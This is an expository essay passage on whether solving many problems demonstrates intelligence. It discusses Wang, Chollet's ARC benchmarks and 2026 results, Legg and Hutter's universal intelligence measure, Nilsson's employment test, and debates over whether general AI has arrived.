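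Accepting this reply means giving up the capability definition, which ignores how a system works inside. If the reply is right, two programs could plan equally good routes for the courier firm every morning even though only one of them is intelligent, and counting good routes would not reveal the difference.

Defining intelligence as adaptation can also bring back the AI effect. Rapaport relays an objection from Daniel Schlegel, who noticed how important the word "capacity" is in Wang's definition. If intelligence were adaptation itself, an action would stop being intelligent once the system understood it well enough not to need to adapt. Wang avoids this by requiring only the capacity to adapt. A dispatcher who plans a familiar route out of habit is still intelligent, because she could change it if a bridge closed. But the best way to find out whether she has that capacity is to close the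 bridge and see what she does, so judging intelligence still relies on evidence about problems solved.

Rapaport doubts that ordinary computation is as unlike thought as Wang believes. Turing developed his abstract computing machine by analysing how a person calculates and devising a procedure that calculates in the same way. Anyone who considers following such a procedure unintelligent when a machine does it would have to explain why it wasn't unintelligent when a person did.

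Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest a compromise in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that keeps adaptation as the main idea but gives more credit for solving complex tasks. Some very intelligent agents, their "Resilient Experts", avoid almost all uncertainty by relying on complex systems with plenty of backup, while "Fragile Geniuses" struggle when knowledge or resources run short. A dispatcher who keeps a spare driver and two alternative routes for every van seldom has to improvise, but it would be strange to consider her less intelligent for that. Under this compromise, the capability definition is secondary, and someone still has to decide which tasks are complex.

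### Problems that bring the rest with them

Alternatively, some problems may depend on so many other abilities that a machine could solve them only if it could do whatever the human mind does. Researchers call such problems AI-complete. They borrowed the term from the theory of computation, in which a problem is NP-complete if its solutions are easy to check and every other problem with easily checked solutions can be translated into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for them all. The computer scientist Stuart Shapiro discussed AI-complete tasks in 1992, and Wang cites him for the idea that mental functions depend on one another.

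Translation seemed to require intelligence. To translate "The drivers took the parcels off the tables because they were wet" into French, a translator has to decide whether "they" means the parcels or the tables, since the French words have different genders. Grammar doesn't settle this, so the translator has to know that people move parcels away from wet surfaces. Another sentence might require knowledge of medicine or of how couples quarrel, so it was natural to think that a good translator must understand nearly everything.

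If this were right, the answer to Wang's question would be that the problems that require intelligence are the AI-complete ones, and a tester would need only one of them instead of 1,500 jobs.

Nobody has shown how to turn a solution to translation into a solution to running a hotel. For NP-complete problems, mathematicians prove that such conversions exist. Calling a problem "AI-complete" is a guess about which methods could solve it, and several of these guesses have turned out to be wrong. People once called language understanding and image recognition AI-complete. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a blog post on GPT-4, says that shallow reasoning combined with a "ridiculously large base of knowledge" turned out to be another way to do such work. GPT-5 could translate well but scored zero for storing new memories on the ten-ability battery.

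Machines learned to translate at the quality clients accept before they could do the rest of what people can do. Perfect translation may still be AI-complete, since translating a great novel could require a full understanding of human life, but hardly any human translator is perfect either.

Some whole jobs may be more likely than single tasks to require general intelligence. A marriage counsellor has to follow what two people say, remember it for months and judge what they can bear to hear. Still, the history of translation is a reason for caution about any job that seems to require general intelligence. The employment test doesn't depend on such guesses, because it counts every job separately, whether or not success at one implies success at another.

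### A suitcase word, or only a label

In 2006, Minsky described words such as "intelligence" as "suitcase words", into which people pack many different meanings. If "intelligence" covers remembering, planning, noticing, persuading and much else, it is not surprising that nobody can say which problems require it. We should instead ask which problems require each of these abilities.

Wang uses the phrase as a criticism. He fears that a field which collects useful solutions to unrelated problems will never have a theory, and that its name will have no core meaning. Rapaport is less worried. He would replace "intelligence" with "cognition", give a list that includes belief, learning, memory, perception and planning, and let research make each item more precise. He says fragmentation hasn't seriously held back mathematics or physics. Wang would answer that researchers in other sciences at least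 agree on the problems to study.

If we accept Minsky's reply, the capability definition can no longer give a single score. A machine could solve most of the problems that need planning and almost none that need memory, and no fact about intelligence would determine how to combine the two results. This favours publishing a profile of separate scores, as the designers of several test batteries recommend.

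Many researchers don't care whether people call their results AI, provided the results are useful. Hayes and Ford came close to this view. They expected the meaning of "cognitive" to shift as the science developed, as the meaning of "energy" had in physics, and thought that ultimately it didn't matter. But labels affect reputations and budgets, and in the same article Hayes and Ford complained that cameras, copiers and battery chargers used ideas from AI without anyone calling them AI. They thought it a tragedy that the field got no credit.

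Someone who takes this view can no longer claim that the list of problems defines intelligence, but can keep it as a list of things worth automating, which may be enough for an engineer.

### Does Nilsson need an answer?

Nilsson's calculation requires only a list of jobs that people do. His reply to colleagues who might find the test too hard was that people do all those jobs. He didn't claim that washing dishes takes intelligence. A machine that could do every job on the list would match people at paid work, whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

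Nilsson defined intelligence in the preface to *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, but his definition doesn't give a list of problems that require it. He called intelligence the quality that lets an entity "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment", and saw it as a continuum with people near one end and many animals and "smart cameras" near the other. A kitchen worker who sees that the bowls are about to run out is showing foresight, so the job belongs on the continuum as much as a geographer's does. Wang would say that this definition is too broad, though Nilsson seems not to have minded.

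However, a version of the AI effect can occur with Nilsson's list. If the list is kept up to date, a job that machines take over completely drops off it, just as a solved problem drops out of $I_t$. Freezing either one at a stated date prevents this.

Wang's objection is stronger against Nilsson's claim that a rise in the fraction of jobs machines can do acceptably means progress toward human-level AI. Special-purpose programs could raise that fraction a long way, many of them by brute-force search or with the help of a rearranged workplace. Employers and workers would need to know about the rise whether or not the work had required intelligence. But Nilsson couldn't tell from the fraction alone whether anyone was closer to building the educable system he wanted.

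## Does solving many problems show intelligence, or only skill?

Thousands of special-purpose programs could together pass the employment test, although Nilsson wanted one educable system. His fraction doesn't distinguish between the two because it asks only whether some machine can do each job. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if machine $j$ can do job $i$ acceptably and 0 if it can't. With $n$ jobs of equal weight, one could calculate either of these fractions:

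$$F_{\text{many}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j a_{ij} \qquad\qquad F_{\text{one}} = \max_j \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ij}$$

Nilsson's measure, $F_{\text{many}}$, is the share of jobs that at least one machine can do. $F_{\text{one}}$ is the share that the best single machine can do. If each of 1,500 jobs has its own program, which can do no other job, $F_{\text{many}}$ is 100 per cent and $F_{\text{one}}$ is less than 0.1 per cent.

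$F_{\text{one}}$ looks closer to what Nilsson wanted, but a company could raise it by installing all 1,500 programs in one robot, which is the "big switch statement" that Adams and colleagues described. Any one person would score very low on $F_{\text{one}}$, but people can learn new jobs, whereas the robot couldn't do a job it had no program for. Wang reports that many AGI researchers think general-purpose and special-purpose systems differ in kind, so adding more programs would never turn a special-purpose system into a general-purpose one.

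### Scoring how fast a machine learns

One way to amend the employment test is to score learning. Wang defines a system's skill as $S(t)$, its score on a set of problems at time $t$. He thinks intelligence is closer to $S'(t)$, the rate at which the score changes with experience. Early IQ tests did something similar by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age. An eight-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 10/8 × 100, or 125.

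Suppose two machines start work as hotel receptionists, and judges accept these invented shares of their work:

| | First day | After one week | After four weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine A | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Machine B | 30% | 65% | 88% |

With an acceptability threshold of 80 per cent, only machine A passes on the first day. After four weeks both pass, but only machine B has shown that it can learn, so B is more likely to adapt if the hotel changes its booking system.

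In an amended test, the builders would hand over a finished machine before the organisers drew a job at random. A supervisor would give the machine the instruction and practice that a new employee gets. The job would count if the machine reached the threshold with no more instruction than a typical human trainee needs. Ng's Turing-AGI test is close to this.

But drawing a job at random doesn't make it unfamiliar. A language model has read about nearly every common occupation, so it might be a good receptionist on the first day. It would then have little room to improve, so its $S'(t)$ would be near zero even if it were an excellent learner. To make the job unfamiliar, the organisers could invent a hotel with odd room categories and its own rules. They would also have to measure the amount of instruction and practice instead of days, because a machine can read a manual in seconds and practise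 all night.

### Success in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They include every problem that a computer could pose, so they don't have to choose a list of jobs.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number measuring how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

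The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning its way of choosing an action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
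- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others, so it scores $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. A simple learner that earns 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 scores about 0.091, roughly 93 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rate the chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program can learn at least a little in almost any environment.

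They needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that, on average, make the simpler guess.

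Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated a related score by sampling. They generated random programs in a language with very few instructions, treated each program as an environment and averaged the rewards an agent earned. They discarded programs that took too long. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so they count for more in the average without separate weighting.

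The choice of programming language can change the results. If a language makes it easy to describe lists, environments built from lists have short programs and so count for more. Legg and Veness say that even a quite limited agent's score could depend significantly on this choice. They suggest that a language modelled on the real world would make the test more realistic, but such a language would be much harder to develop. The employment test has a similar problem, since its score depends on who wrote the list of jobs and how they weighted it.

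*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Wang objects that the measure ignores the time and computing power an agent uses. The measure's ideal agent considers every possible future before each move. Legg and Hutter had already argued that we don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. But the tests we give people nearly always have a time limit, and a dispatcher has to plan the morning's deliveries before the drivers leave.

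### How efficiently a system acquires skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that adding up a system's performance on many problems does not measure its intelligence, because builders can give a program almost any skill by writing enough knowledge into it or letting it practise enough. He defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This definition takes account of the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how much new situations differ from those it has met.

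Suppose two programs plan routes in Osaka equally well. One practised on ten million Osaka routes, and the other on fifty routes in Lyon. They have the same skill, but if they started with the same knowledge, the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

He also ranks systems by how far they can generalize beyond what they have seen. A correct sorting program doesn't generalize at all, because nothing about a new list is uncertain. An image classifier that recognizes new photographs of cats generalizes locally, within one known task. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalize broadly. People generalize even further, to tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have done before.

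Chollet thinks a good test has to be new to the machine's builders as well as to the machine. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Evans knew what the puzzles were like and could work out how to solve them, so the program's success was largely his own. Adding more tasks doesn't fix this if builders know them all in advance. Nilsson's list has the same weakness, because a company can prepare a machine for every job on it. This matters to anyone who takes the score as evidence of intelligence, though not to an employer who only wants one of those jobs done.

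### The ARC results

Chollet's own test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw on knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as how to recognise an object or count, so that education gives little advantage. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the scored puzzles secret to limit the value of practice.

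The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

Machines improved very quickly in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the contest results the foundation released on December 4. The other scores come from ARC Prize and NVIDIA (2026), which put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 inside a larger agent system called AVO.

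| Test | Entrant | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 contest winner | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2026 contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 contest winner, Tufa Labs | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, with its earlier reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 alone | about 30% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 in NVIDIA's system | 100% |

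The contest scores aren't directly comparable with the others, because contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one high-scoring entry learns a game. The agent tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules. It then records which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out in its own files, which it can reread later. Nobody trained the model on the test games, so whatever it learned about them came from playing.

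The same model can get very different scores in different set-ups. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected. It scored higher in a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 solved all six levels once it had access to its earlier reasoning.

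The higher scores are the relevant ones for the employment test, since an employer would use the whole system. For Chollet's purposes, it also matters how much the engineers knew about the games when they built the system around the model. Keeping a model's reasoning is a general improvement that would help with almost any long task, whereas a routine written specially for exploring grid games would be closer to what Evans did.

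GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently by one measure, needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. But this measure leaves out the model's training, which Chollet's definition counts as experience. People also bring years of experience to the games, though they have read far less. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

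Some critics think the puzzles are too narrow. Wang likes Chollet's definition but considers the original ARC too specific because it depends entirely on vision. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Results from freelance work support this concern. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and can work out an unfamiliar game faster than most people. Yet its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much freelance work an AI can complete to a standard a client would accept, was only 20.8 per cent.

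ARC Prize replaces its tests as machines master them, but each new version must still be solvable by ordinary people. That requirement distinguishes the practice from the AI effect, which it might otherwise resemble. As long as the foundation can find puzzles that ordinary people can solve and machines can't, it has evidence of a gap between them. Being unable to find any more would be evidence that the gap has closed, at least for puzzles of this kind.

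### Testing abilities instead of tasks

In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo argues that we can infer little about what else a machine can do from its success at one task. Computers beat the best chess players in the late 1990s but took another 20 years to do the same at Go, using completely different methods. Robots have cleaned floors in people's homes for years, but when he wrote, none could properly clear a table full of objects.

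He recommends testing abilities, which he distinguishes from skills. Playing the guitar and programming in Python are skills. Abilities, such as planning and visual processing, let someone acquire skills. He lists 14, including navigation, attention, understanding other minds and judging one's own chances of success. He counts two abilities as separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. He leaves out processing speed, which the ten-ability battery by Hendrycks and colleagues includes.

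This approach would suit an employer whose work keeps changing, because a machine with the right abilities could learn next year's tasks as well as this year's. But nobody can observe an ability directly. If a robot fails to fetch a parcel, it may have failed to see the parcel, plan a route or understand the request. To find out which, a tester has to vary one demand at a time, for example by putting the same parcel in plain view. Hernández-Orallo accepts that a single test will usually involve several abilities, and he proposes mapping which abilities each test requires. Testers would still need tasks, but they would choose them for what they reveal about the machine's abilities.

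### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang would test for the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, which is more basic than any list of abilities. Wang uses "insufficient" to mean that the system has limited processing power and memory, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and that those tasks can be about anything.

A dispatcher works under all three. When a driver is off sick, a bridge is closed and a customer is on the phone, she can't compare every possible plan or look up the right answer. She does the best she can with what she knows, and what happens that morning may change what she does next time. Wang considers a fixed ability the opposite of intelligence, so in his view a program that always plans routes the same way has none, even if its routes are better than hers. He grants that such a program would be the better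 choice where conditions hardly change.

This definition explains why a child seems intelligent and a calculator doesn't, but it is hard to use as a measure because Wang judges adaptation by the attempt, not the result. If a delivery system learns the pattern of Friday traffic and then plans badly because this Friday is a holiday, it has still adapted under this definition. A tester who sees only late parcels couldn't tell this system from one that had learned nothing.

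Wang also doubts that researchers can put all systems on one scale. He would compare only systems whose builders had similar aims, and even then he expects many pairs to have no clear winner. He suggests that a system's "IQ" could be the percentage of comparable systems it outperforms. That number would change whenever someone built a new system, so it couldn't measure the field's progress.

It is unclear how the definition applies to current language models. Wang describes the usual kind of machine learning as training that raises a system's score until it levels off, after which the system's ability is fixed. A language model fits this description if we count only the trained model. But an agent that writes down the rules of a game as it discovers them gets better with experience, and its notes can be kept indefinitely. Whether it is intelligent in Wang's sense may depend on whether we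 count the notes as part of the system.

### Has general intelligence already arrived?

All these proposals require more than a long record of success. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that such a record is enough and that general intelligence is already here. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case, and several philosophers responded in the comments.

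Chen and his co-authors start from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They accept that there is no exact threshold. But we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and which problems they solve, and we become more confident as evidence accumulates. They think we should judge machines the same way, and that we already have more evidence from language models than we ask of most people.

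The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied with an old counterexample: an enormous table listing a good answer to every possible question. A machine that looked up its answers there would do as well as a person in any written test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He added that we take good answers from people as evidence of intelligence partly because we know they have human brains and aren't copying. We know that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so the same answers from a model are weaker evidence.

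Maudlin's example shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but it does less to show that good answers aren't good evidence of intelligence. A table can contain only answers that somebody or something has already worked out, and no one had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture before an AI found it. Success at problems that nobody had solved rules out copying, which is why Chollet demands that tests be new to the system's builders as well as to the system. It doesn't rule out Maudlin's other suspicion, that the machine solved them by a process very unlike ours. Whether that matters depends on whether one defines intelligence by what a system can do or by how it works.

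The dispute over learning bears most directly on whether solving problems shows intelligence or only skill. Critics point out that children learn words and concepts from far fewer examples than language models need. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet would still say that the faster learner is more intelligent, at least if both started with the same knowledge. In the comments, Elisa Freschi argued that the huge difference in data suggests that babies recognise patterns differently from language models. Another commenter, David Duffy, doubted that needing more data makes the two processes fundamentally different.

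Other objections concern what the definition leaves out. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals and pursuing them as circumstances change. Chen and his co-authors concede that language models mostly act only when given a task, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions. An oracle could perhaps be intelligent, but it couldn't run a hotel, because a manager has to notice problems, such as a strange noise from the lift, without being asked. Daniel Story found it inconsistent that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what people can do but call it a human-centred bias to require the physical control that many human tasks involve.

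### Jagged AGI

Mollick takes a position between the two sides. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind human experts in areas that are hard to predict.

One of his experiments resembles a test of learning. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions for this existed. The model read the code of the two apps that controlled the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the joystick, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt. This is only one anecdote from a user with early access, but it shows a machine working out how to use an unfamiliar device, the sort of thing Nilsson hoped an educable system would do.

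The weaknesses Mollick found were mostly in taste and judgement. He asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it enjoyable. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a childish game in which visitors had to ring bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it never found one itself. He also asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and need only 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and produced a plan that would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped the project before the business began trading, because he worried that it would take customers' money and fail to deliver.

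This jaggedness weakens the argument from a long record of success, much as Davis's objection weakens the evidence from exams. Even if a jagged machine has done nine difficult tasks well, an employer still has to check whether it can do a tenth.
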